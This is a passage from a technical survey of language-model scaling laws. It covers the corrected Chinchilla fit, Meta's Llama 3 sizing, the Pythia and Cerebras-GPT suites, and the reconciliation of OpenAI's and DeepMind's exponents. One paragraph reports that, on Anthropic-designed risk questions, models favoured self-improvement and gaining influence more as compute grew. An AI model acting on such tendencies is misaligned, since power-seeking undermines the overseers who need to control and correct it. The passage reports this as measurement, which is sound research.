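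The correction therefore supports the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter and brings DeepMind's three methods into rough agreement. But the rule is still imprecise. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

The faulty constants had spread widely within two years, as researchers used the direct fit for questions that the 20-token rule can't answer. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of how long to train a small model that will serve many users, how much carbon is emitted in lowering the loss, and whether developers will run out of text. Some of the affected papers came from Epoch AI itself, including one that gave an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers. These results may need revision even though DeepMind's main advice was right.

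### Llama 3's best model size

Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model with the IsoFLOP parabola method described earlier, extrapolating by a factor of 3,800 in compute. The resulting recommendation was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. Meta then trained a 405-billion-parameter model, which it called "approximately compute-optimal".

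Meta published a graph of these runs but no table. Open Athena, a research organisation that studies how well the fitting methods work, read values off the graph by hand, and its public dataset, *IsoFLOP Scaling Law Experiments*, contains 133 points from it at ten compute budgets. The graph shows loss against training tokens, so the model sizes are calculated from compute and tokens as N = C/(6D).

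In March 2026 the group reported that it had reanalyzed these points with Meta's parabola method and found that the best number of tokens grows with compute with an exponent of 0.537, where Meta had printed 0.53. The hand-read points were therefore good enough to reproduce Meta's analysis. The extra digit also largely explains why Meta's printed formula gives a figure so far below 16.55 trillion tokens. With an exponent of 0.537, the formula gives 15.8 trillion.

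The group then fitted the full equation for L(N, D) to the same points. By this fit, the parabola method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. Because compute is fixed, it had also underestimated the number of parameters by the same factor, so its ratio of tokens to parameters was too high by that factor squared. The direct fit lowers the ratio from about 41 to about 17, which at Meta's budget means a model of roughly 610 billion parameters trained on 10.4 trillion tokens.

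That is close to Chinchilla's 20, so Meta's apparent departure from the older rule may come more from the fitting method than from any difference between the companies' models. The match could also be a coincidence, since Meta used different text and a different tokenizer.

### Why a parabola can give the wrong minimum

An IsoFLOP curve isn't a true parabola. Let w be the distance from the best model size on a natural logarithmic scale, so that a model e^w times the best size trains on 1/e^w of the best number of tokens. If P and Q are the loss penalties for limited size and limited data at the best split, then along the curve

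L = E + Pe^(−αw) + Qe^(βw)

The first exponential rises to the left, where models are too small, and the second rises to the right, where models have too little data. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric, and a parabola fitted to evenly spread points has its minimum in the right place. If α is larger than β, the curve is steeper on the left. A parabola is equally steep on both sides, so the best-fitting one has its minimum too far to the right, and the method gives a model size that is too large.

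Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* measures this bias on noise-free artificial data generated from equations whose best split is known. With DeepMind's printed exponents, and models ranging from an eighth of the best size to eight times it, extrapolating to 10²⁴ FLOP gives 3.92 trillion tokens, only 2.9% below the correct 4.04 trillion. When α is three times β, the error over the same range is 14%. Sampling a wider range of sizes increases the error, because the curve is less like a parabola further from its minimum.

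The mistake is hard to notice because it moves the minimum by the same factor at every compute budget. When researchers plot the minima against compute, they still get a straight line with the correct slope, but the whole line is too high or too low. They can therefore recommend the wrong model even though their exponent is correct.

The range of model sizes that researchers sample also affects the fit. They don't know the best size in advance, and if they guess wrong, most of their points fall on one side of the true minimum and the fitted minimum shifts towards the middle of the sampled range. The slope is still correct if the guess is off by the same factor at every budget. If the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. In Open Athena's simulations of such a drift, the recommended number of tokens was up to 35%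 too high. The group saw signs of off-centre sampling in the published curves of DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, though it considers all three studies careful.

For Llama 3, the placement of the runs is a likelier cause of the error than asymmetry between α and β, unless the exponent of 0.537 is badly wrong. That exponent implies that α is slightly larger than β, which makes the recommended number of tokens too low, but Meta's was apparently too high. The 60% error is larger than any in the noise-free simulations, so noise in the data and the longer extrapolation probably also contributed.

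Filtering the data supports this explanation. The group removed points that lay far out on one side of a valley, single points that broke with an otherwise smooth curve, and whole budgets at which the points formed no clear valley. Applying these filters to the Llama 3 points brought the results of the parabola method and the direct fit closer together. On DeepMind's runs, the share of compute that would be wasted by following the parabola method's recommendation fell from 37.9% to 12.5%, as judged by a direct fit to the unfiltered data. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from a minority of badly placed or uninformative runs, although filtering adds another choice that an analyst makes after seeing the data.

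The direct fit avoids this bias because it doesn't use a parabola, but it assumes that real losses follow the Chinchilla equation exactly. The simulations can't test that assumption because they generate their data from the same equation. The 60% for Llama 3 is therefore the difference between the two methods' results, and the true error could be smaller or larger.

### Why the error costs so little

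The group estimates that Meta could have reached the same loss with only 6.5% less compute at the corrected split, even though a model trained on 41 tokens per parameter is very different to build and run from one trained on 17. The saving is small because the loss curve is flat around its minimum, which Meta had noticed in its own runs.

Suppose for simplicity that α and β both equal γ. At the best split, the penalties for limited size and limited data are then equal. If the dataset is k times too large and the model k times too small, the size penalty grows by a factor of k^γ and the data penalty shrinks by the same factor. Their sum grows by a factor of

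(k^γ + k^(−γ))/2

With k = 1.6 and γ = 0.35, the size penalty rises by 18% and the data penalty falls by 15%, so their sum rises by only about 1.4%. At the best split, this sum is proportional to C^(−γ/2), so a 1.4% rise corresponds to about 7% of the compute, close to the group's 6.5% for Llama 3.

The wasted compute grows roughly with the square of the error on a logarithmic scale, so moderate errors waste little compared with large ones. If the dataset were 2.56 times too large (1.6 squared), the sum of the penalties would be 5.5% too high and the developer would waste about 26% of its compute.

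At Meta's full compute budget, the corrected Chinchilla constants give a loss of about 1.892 at 17 tokens per parameter and 1.893 at around 41, a difference of only about 0.001. Meta's text and tokenizer differ from DeepMind's, so the loss values don't apply to Llama 3, but the difference is probably the right order of magnitude.

A flat minimum is also hard to locate. By the same constants, missing the optimum by a factor of 1.6 at Meta's largest experimental budget would raise the loss by less than 0.005, while the scatter around fitted curves in published IsoFLOP experiments is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. Small random variations in the data can therefore move the estimated minimum a long way, and two competent teams can disagree by a factor of two about the best ratio while agreeing closely about the loss. Developers' estimates of the best split are considerably less exact than their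 published figures suggest, but planning a single run doesn't require an exact value.

In a run this large, 6.5% of the compute is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 25 times as much as the largest Delphi run used. The group estimated the cost at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Meta may have recovered some of that through the lower running costs of a smaller model.

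### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Others found DeepMind's mistake partly because DeepMind had described its method well enough for them to repeat it. Most scaling papers don't describe their methods that well. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 of them, of which 45 give a fitted scaling law. Only 28 describe how the curve was fitted, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide scores or model checkpoints. Li and colleagues found full fitting details in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, but found neither the fitting algorithm nor the measure of error in OpenAI's 2020 paper or in the papers on Llama 3 and DeepSeek LLM. If one of those fits had stopped too early, it would be much harder for an outsider to find out.

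The missing details can change the recommended model size. Li and colleagues refitted three sets of runs: the reconstructed Chinchilla data, runs from an earlier attempt to reconcile OpenAI's and DeepMind's results, and their own new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied one choice at a time. Some choices hardly mattered, such as using C ≈ 6ND instead of a more careful count of operations. Others changed the recommended size a lot, including the learning rate, the starting point of the search, and whether the fit included the largest models.

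One of their tests shows the risk of designing a study around the 20-token rule. They fitted the equation once to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and once to runs with at least 22. Above 10²² FLOP, the first fit put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22. Both estimates fell within the range used to select the runs, so a study that trains only near 20 tokens per parameter could easily "confirm" 20 in the same way.

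The fitting software can also affect the results. In Open Athena's first write-up, a standard search over all five constants got α wrong by up to 5% on noise-free artificial data. The group preferred a method that searches only over α and β and calculates the best E, A and B for each pair with simple linear algebra, which leaves far fewer places for the search to get stuck. In its later version, the group set up the five-constant search differently, and the errors almost disappeared.

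The correction to Chinchilla also depends on a choice of this kind. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs in which large models were trained on very little text, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Including the five raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error several times larger than the new value of B. Besiroglu and colleagues say their main conclusions don't change, and their appendix lists a = 0.512 for this fit. But the α and β it lists, 0.345 and 0.452, give a = 0.57. The Open Athena group also got about 0.57 when it fitted 217 runs from another copy of DeepMind's data. An exponent of 0.57 would mean that models should grow noticeably faster than their datasets, so the best number of tokens per parameter would fall as compute rises.

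Leaving the five runs out is reasonable, because no developer would train a model on so little text and an equation can be accurate in the range that matters without holding at the extremes. But nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether those runs had a technical fault or whether loss behaves that way when data is so scarce. Outsiders also can't explain why the graph has 245 dots when DeepMind trained more than 400 models. According to Li and colleagues, DeepMind says the graph includes them all. Researchers who reanalyze published results can test what a developer inferred from its runs, but they have to trust the runs themselves. They would have to train new models to find out whether a badly chosen learning rate or a missing run has distorted the data.

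## Open model suites and the predicted fall in loss

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both released in the spring of 2023, let outsiders test, without relying on OpenAI's or DeepMind's training runs, whether loss falls as a power law. Both suites were trained on the Pile, a dataset of text from 22 sources.

### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The eight models trained on each dataset used the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints, or copies made during the training process, of each model: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000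 steps. It also released a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at any step.

Biderman and colleagues wanted to know how models change during training, and how those changes depend on model size. They tested, for example, whether models are more likely to memorise passages that come late in training, and found that position made little difference. That experiment requires knowing the order in which the models saw the text. Comparing models of different sizes is also easier if they differ in little else, so the team used one design throughout, including an arrangement of layers that other researchers advised against for models below 6 billion parameters.

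The same choices make Pythia hard to use for estimating a scaling law. In the equation L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the last term, the data penalty, is the same for every finished Pythia model because D is always 300 billion tokens. A fit to those models therefore can't separate the data penalty from the irreducible loss, E. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the penalty is about 0.13, so a researcher who had only such runs would estimate E at about 1.95 instead of 1.82.

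A Pythia checkpoint from halfway through training has seen 150 billion tokens, but its loss is probably higher than that of a model whose full run was planned for 150 billion. Models improve as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, comes down. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve and reaches a tenth of its peak only at the end of the run. Halfway through, it is still at 55% of its peak, whereas the shorter run would have finished at 10%. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the same kind of mismatch between learning-rate schedule and training length for OpenAI's preference for very large models.

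Pythia can still show how loss depends on size when data is plentiful. Dey and colleagues measured the models' losses on the Pile's test set. Between the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, each doubling of non-embedding parameters lowers the loss by about 4.6%, close to the 5% that Kaplan and colleagues reported. Between the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, a doubling would lower it by only about 3.3%. The equation implies this slowdown, because the size penalty shrinks as models grow while the data penalty stays the same.

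### Cerebras-GPT and its curve

Cerebras designed its suite to measure how loss falls with compute. The seven models have 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so model and dataset grew together. The largest took nearly 9,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Dey and colleagues fitted

L(f) = (f / (5.984 × 10²²))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

Here f is the training compute in FLOP. The constant 5.984 × 10²² is the compute at which the first term equals 1, and 0.5066 is the fitted floor on the loss. The equation has the same form as the curve OpenAI used for GPT-4.

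The 13-billion-parameter model used 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing by 5.984 × 10²² gives 0.384, and raising that to the power −0.0737 gives 1.073. Adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.580, compared with the 1.572 that Dey and colleagues measured. The table shows the same calculation for every model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Measured loss | Loss from the equation | Difference |
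|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.2 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.608 | 2.603 | +0.2% |
| 256 million | 5.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.349 | 2.369 | −0.8% |
| 590 million | 11.8 billion | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.181 | 2.168 | +0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 26.3 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.997 | 1.992 | +0.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 53 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 | 1.849 | −0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 133 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.704 | 1.687 | +1.0% |
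| 13 billion | 257 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.572 | 1.580 | −0.5% |

All seven models are within about 1% of the curve, but they were all used to fit it, so the table alone doesn't show that the curve can predict the loss of other models. Dey and colleagues also fitted a similar curve to only the six smaller models, and it came within 0.5% of the loss that the 13-billion-parameter model later reached. This was a real extrapolation, but by a factor of only 3.7, compared with at least 10,000 in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

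Other curves do just as well over such a short extrapolation. A plain power law with no floor, fitted to the same six models, predicts a loss of 1.570 for the seventh, only 0.1% too low. Its exponent is 0.055, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, close to the 11% in OpenAI's 2020 results. The two curves differ more at Llama 3 405B's compute, where the published equation gives 1.13 and the plain power law 1.04. Cerebras-GPT is therefore good evidence that loss falls smoothly across four orders of magnitude of compute, but very weak evidence about where it would level off.

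Some of the scatter around the curve comes from differences in training settings. The scatter has a standard deviation of 0.66%, while repeated runs of the same small model with different random seeds vary by about 0.35%. For the seven runs, Cerebras took learning rates and batch sizes from earlier work and adjusted them by model size, and it raised the largest model's batch size partway through training.

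Cerebras then trained five more models, of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with maximal update parameterization. This method let Dey and colleagues tune settings on a 40-million-parameter model and scale them for the larger ones. They report that the scatter fell to 0.04%, although the rounded figures in their tables give about 0.16%. Both are lower than the variation between repeated runs, so some luck was probably involved. Even so, an outsider who sees a model miss a scaling curve by 1% should suspect its learning rate before doubting the power law.

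### Where the two suites meet

Pythia's largest model was trained on 25.3 tokens per parameter, close to the Cerebras ratio, and its loss is only 0.3% above the Cerebras-GPT curve. The smaller Pythia models were trained on far more text for their size, and their losses are further above the curve, as one would expect if too much of their compute went to data. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model used the same compute as Cerebras's 2.7-billion-parameter model but reached a loss of 1.971, compared with 1.834 for the Cerebras model.

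Dey and colleagues also estimated how quickly DeepMind's models got worse as they moved away from 20 tokens per parameter. They read points off a graph in the Chinchilla paper at three compute budgets, checked the result against a fourth, and got

relative increase in loss = 0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))²

where τ is the number of tokens per parameter. The formula assumes that 20 is the best ratio, and the increase grows with the square of the distance from it on a logarithmic scale. The table compares it with six of the Pythia models.

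| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Distance above the Cerebras-GPT curve | Increase implied by DeepMind's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,300 | 2.504 | 22% | 17% |
| 410 million | 730 | 1.971 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 210 | 1.793 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 110 | 1.720 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 43 | 1.626 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 12 billion | 25 | 1.582 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

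The last two columns agree to within a percentage point for every model except the smallest, which is far outside the range anyone would choose for efficiency. I find this agreement more impressive than the 0.3%.

 DeepMind trained on MassiveText, its own private collection, so the agreement in these columns cannot be a peculiarity of the Pile.

The 0.3% gap is smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, so the 12-billion-parameter model could easily have been 1% off without anything being wrong. Known differences between the suites may also have cancelled out. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that tends to lower the loss slightly, but it also uses the layer arrangement that some researchers think raises it.

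Dey and colleagues probably tested an early version of Pythia, too. They released their models in March 2023, and EleutherAI replaced the first version of Pythia with a retrained one on 31 March. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Dey and colleagues reported a score of 38.9% for the 160-million-parameter model, while Biderman and colleagues reported 32.8%, a gap many times the standard error of 0.7 points. In the early version, the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. Ending at zero often lowers the final loss a little, which may have brought the two largest models closer to the curve.

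The agreement between the suites is good evidence that the measurements are sound, because the two groups used different code, tokenizers and hardware. It is much weaker evidence that the same curve would appear on other text, because both suites consist of similar transformers trained on the Pile, and Dey and colleagues tested them on the same held-out part of it.

### Why closed models do not fit on the same graph

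Adding GPT-4 or Chinchilla to the Cerebras-GPT graph to see whether they fall on the line would be meaningless, because their losses were measured on different text. The 13-billion-parameter Cerebras model is not better than Chinchilla, yet its loss is 1.57, while DeepMind's printed equation gives 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used 25 times as much compute. The Cerebras figure is even below 1.82, the corrected estimate of the irreducible loss on DeepMind's text.

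A model's loss depends partly on the test text. Computer code and repetitive documents are easier to predict than novels, so a test set with more code or repetition gives a lower loss. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its internal codebase, so nobody outside the company can test another model on the same text.

The tokenizer matters as well, because loss is an average per token and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. The Pile comes to about 371 billion tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer that Cerebras used, but only 334 billion with Pythia's. Each Pythia token covers about 11% more text and is correspondingly harder to predict. Dey and colleagues corrected for this by converting every loss to its GPT-2 equivalent. Without the correction, Pythia 12B would have appeared to be about 11% above the curve. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting bits per byte:

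bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

The number of bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer. But converting loss per token to loss per byte requires the token count for the test text, which developers rarely publish.

Training data affects test loss even when the test text and tokenizer are the same. The Pythia 12B model trained on the Pile without near-duplicates has a test loss of 1.601, against 1.582 for the ordinary version. Yet it scores slightly higher on average across seven downstream tasks (56.4% against 56.2%). The ordinary version had the advantage of being trained on text prepared in the same way as the test text. A closed model might do worse on the Pile because it was trained on other sources, or unfairly well because its training data included the test documents.

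Scaling studies differ even in how they count compute. Dey and colleagues included operations that the 6ND rule leaves out, which make up a larger share of the total in small models. Their count is about 1.8 times the 6ND figure for the smallest model and about 1.15 times for the largest. Switching to 6ND would widen the range of compute between these models and lower the exponent of a plain power law fitted to the results by around 5%.

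Outsiders can compare the form of the curve: whether loss falls smoothly, whether a power law with or without a floor describes it, and roughly how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers it. On these points, results from the open suites match those from OpenAI and DeepMind. Comparing exponents takes more care. The exponent in the Cerebras equation is 0.0737, well above OpenAI's 0.050, but most of the difference comes from the floor, which OpenAI's equation lacks. With the floor included, the total loss at the 13-billion-parameter model's compute falls with a local exponent of about 0.050.

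### Loss on other kinds of text

Later suites cover more corpora. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* reports on 255 models, 85 trained on each of three corpora: the Common Pile (openly licensed and public-domain text), DCLM Baseline (filtered web text), and Nemotron-CC (web text mixed with passages rewritten by language models). Loss fell smoothly with compute on all three, which largely answers the worry that the pattern is specific to the original Pile.

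The project also asked whether loss falls equally fast on different kinds of test text. If the loss on each of two kinds follows a power law in compute F, so does their ratio:

loss on text 1 / loss on text 2 = γF^Δβ

Here γ reflects the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. If text 1 starts with the higher loss, the gap narrows as compute grows when Δβ is negative and widens when Δβ is positive.

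On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the gaps between subjects narrowed as training compute increased. Models trained on the Common Pile did 29% worse in the humanities than in science and mathematics at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the gap was within 5% at 10²⁰. For models trained on DCLM Baseline, it shrank only from 21% to 12%, so the training text affects how quickly the gap narrows.

The researchers compared losses on regional varieties of English with losses on American English, using written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples each country in the same way. Loss fell for every variety. The gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English, hardly changed for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English by 0.3% to 0.9% for each tenfold increase in compute. Across ten varieties, loss tended to fall faster for countries that had more English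 speakers online when the corpus was collected (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). This fits the idea that models improve faster on text resembling what is most common in their training data, though ten varieties is a small sample and countries with many English speakers online differ from the others in other ways.

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found less variation among collections of web text. They trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with many combinations of width and depth, and released more than 4,000 checkpoints. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which avoids Pythia's problem of checkpoints from different stages of decay. When they measured the larger models' losses on four web collections, the losses shifted up or down from one collection to the next, but the models stayed in the same order. A researcher who only wants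 to know which of two models is better can therefore probably use any of the four.

Loss does not fall on every text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* includes questions that Anthropic designed to reveal risky tendencies. With more compute, the models gave a higher probability to answers that favour self-improvement or gaining influence. For answers that favour scheming or resisting correction, the probability stayed level or fell slightly. This does not contradict the scaling laws, which describe the average loss on text like the training data rather than the loss on a particular sentence.

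These exponents come from only a hundredfold range of compute, and the project treats its laws as "empirical diagnostics", not as fundamental. Still, they show that a model can improve at very different rates on different material, and that a single loss curve can hide these differences. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss on its own codebase is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the loss fell on legal documents or Nigerian newspapers.

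## How to divide compute between model size and data

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT each set the amount of training text by a fixed rule, so neither suite could test developers' claims about the best split between model size and data. Those claims conflict with each other. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as about C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated about C^0.5.

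Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and now has 100 times as much compute. Under OpenAI's exponent, it should make the model 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data, for 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens, or 2.4 tokens per parameter. Under DeepMind's, it should use ten times as much of each, for 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. According to the corrected Chinchilla constants, DeepMind's plan could reach the same loss as OpenAI's with about two-thirds of the compute. If the budget grew 100-fold again, DeepMind's plan would need only about a quarter. These constants come from DeepMind's own runs, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it shows how a wrong exponent wastes a larger share of compute as the budget grows.

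### Changing OpenAI's set-up step by step

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedules for the difference between OpenAI's result and DeepMind's. They had shown that a schedule of the wrong length raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, most of them at universities, tested the effect on the exponent in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced OpenAI's result, then changed the set-up one step at a time until they got DeepMind's.

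They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, at budgets of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used two datasets: OpenWebText2, a public collection that resembles OpenAI's WebText2, and RefinedWeb, a much larger collection from a general web crawl. To find the best model size at each budget, they drew a flexible curve through the points instead of a parabola, which avoids the bias Open Athena later described.

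The exponent to be explained was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured. They lowered it to 0.73 with a theoretical correction for having trained small models with batches that were too large. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate after the warm-up.

| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets (RefinedWeb) |
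|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, here about 50,000. OpenAI left this layer out of its counts of parameters and compute. The layer makes up 94% of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained but only 8% of the largest, so leaving it out raises the ratio between their sizes from 174 to about 2,500. If the true exponent were exactly 0.5, a 174-fold increase in model size would go with a 30,000-fold increase in compute. Leaving out the last layer would change these increases to 2,500-fold and about 430,000-fold, making the exponent appear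 to be 0.60.

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. OpenAI used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. A model with 5 million parameters would reach 20 tokens per parameter after about 100 million tokens, only a fifteenth of the way through the warm-up. Small models therefore needed far more text than they should have, and the best amount of data seemed to start high and grow slowly. The team instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

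Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind mainly suspected of causing its disagreement with OpenAI, explains little of it. OpenAI had planned its decay for runs of 131 billion tokens, but at these budgets the best runs never used more than 10 billion, so their learning rate fell by less than 1.5%. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the team later reached 0.50 with no decay. Decay does lower the loss, more so at larger budgets. DeepMind was partly right about the schedule, because the warm-up is part of it and did contribute to the disagreement. The survey by Li and colleagues wrongly lists decay among the causes that the team identified.

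The last step was to tune the optimizer. OpenAI used batches of about half a million tokens for every model, so a small model near its best ratio would take only a few hundred training steps. The team used 642 runs on small models to find good batch sizes and learning rates, then extended the trends to larger models. Batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to about 1.3 million for the largest. When the team kept these settings but went back to OpenAI's way of counting and its long warm-up, it got 0.72, almost exactly OpenAI's corrected figure.

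OpenAI could not have told from the quality of the fit that its exponent was wrong. On RefinedWeb, the line with the wrong exponent of 0.84 explains 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than the line with an exponent of 0.50.

The team chose the settings that gave the lowest loss on RefinedWeb, whatever exponent resulted, and the same settings worked on OpenWebText2. This is some evidence against the suspicion that they kept making corrections only until they reached DeepMind's number. They tuned the settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour DeepMind's rule, but when they used those runs to estimate the effect of separate settings for every ratio, the exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from OpenAI's. A bigger problem is that they report no exponent for tuned settings combined with a matched decay, which is closer to how developers train.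 Since decay lowered the exponent by 0.03 in the earlier step, the reported range of 0.49 to 0.50 for RefinedWeb is probably too narrow.

All three causes matter less at larger scale. The last layer becomes a small share of the model, a fixed warm-up becomes a small share of the run, and performance depends less on the exact settings. OpenAI had measured a real pattern in small models trained in a particular way, then extrapolated it to sizes where it no longer held. When Porian and colleagues extrapolated their final fit more than 20,000-fold, to Chinchilla's compute budget, the predicted model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's. Their experiments used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, roughly 0.5% of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

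### An explanation from published numbers

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They worked out what OpenAI would have found if DeepMind's equation were true.

OpenAI had counted parameters without the embedding tables. In its models the last layer probably reused the main table, so leaving out one meant leaving out the other. If a transformer keeps the same proportions as it grows, its other parameters increase with the cube of its width, but the embedding table increases only in proportion to the width. With n for the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the total is therefore

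N = n + ωn^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted this to the model sizes that DeepMind had published and got ω = 47,491, which makes the two parts equal when n is about 10 million. In much smaller models the second part dominates, so N grows only as the cube root of n, and the size penalty A/N^α shrinks as n^(−α/3). The formula for the exponent, a = β/(α + β), then becomes

a = β/(α/3 + β)

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, this gives an exponent of 0.76 for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones. In between, the relation between n and compute isn't a power law, but Pearce and Song fitted one to simulated training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones.

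They then trained five real models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from OpenAI's decay scheme to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although DeepMind's explanation implied that it should fall. The exponent was 0.58 when they used one learning rate for all five models, without decay, and 0.49 when they chose the best rate for each.

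Both papers identify parameter counting as the largest cause and find that decay matters little, but they differ on how much remains to be explained. Pearce and Song tried to explain OpenAI's corrected figure of 0.73, and parameter counting at small sizes accounts for all of it and slightly more. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected figure, and counting the last layer lowered it by only 0.13 on RefinedWeb and 0.17 on OpenWebText2. They needed the warm-up and the optimizer settings to explain the rest.

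The training experiments are better evidence on this point. The algebra shows that parameter counting could produce an exponent like 0.73, but it can't rule out other influences on OpenAI's runs, and Pearce and Song did not examine the warm-up. Their experiments also used about a thousandth of the compute. Still, the three causes don't have fixed shares. The team corrected the counting first, and its effect might have looked larger or smaller if they had corrected it last.

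### DeepSeek and the quality of the data

The Chinese company DeepSeek suspected that the training text affects how best to divide compute between model size and data. Its 2024 paper on its first large language models used IsoFLOP experiments but measured model size by the number of operations the model performs per token, instead of the usual parameter count. The count included attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, and left out the last layer. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek found that this measure predicted the loss at large scale better than two ordinary parameter counts. Porian and colleagues believe that DeepSeek counted twice as many attention operations as its models needed, because each token is compared only with earlier ones. In their own experiments, including attention made little difference to the exponents.

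DeepSeek repeated the analysis on three datasets. Open Athena lists the exponents as 0.450 for an early version of DeepSeek's own data, 0.524 for a later version, and 0.578 for OpenWebText2. For 100 times the compute, the lowest exponent means a model 8 times as large, and the highest means one 14 times as large. DeepSeek considered the later version of its data cleaner than the early one, and OpenWebText2 cleaner still. It concluded that a developer with better data should put more of any extra compute into model size. DeepSeek suggested that differences in data might also explain part of the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind.

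Porian and colleagues did not reproduce DeepSeek's result for OpenWebText2. They got 0.518, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.54, which excludes DeepSeek's figure. They suggest that DeepSeek's larger runs used up the dataset, which has only about 30 billion tokens, and had to repeat text. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text, so repetition would make increasing model size look more effective than adding data.

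Repetition is a less obvious explanation for the difference between the two versions of DeepSeek's own data, but outsiders can't examine that difference because DeepSeek released neither the data nor the small runs. DeepSeek also made its own judgement of the text's quality, and a gap of 0.07 could come partly from the badly centred sampling that Open Athena saw in DeepSeek's IsoFLOP curves. The best split plausibly depends on data quality, but DeepSeek's evidence for this is thin. Its work on training settings has held up better. Porian and colleagues compared their rule for the best batch size with DeepSeek's and found that the exponents differed by less than 0.05, although the recommended learning rates differed by a factor of two to three.

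### Model shape and the choice of runs

Exponents can differ by more than DeepSeek's did even when the training text is the same. McLeish and colleagues trained all their Gemstones models on one dataset and then fitted scaling laws to different selections of checkpoints. Their first method finds the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute, and their second fits the Chinchilla equation directly.

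| Checkpoints used | Exponent from lowest losses | Exponent from direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| All from the main runs | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate brought down to zero | 0.60 | 0.70 |

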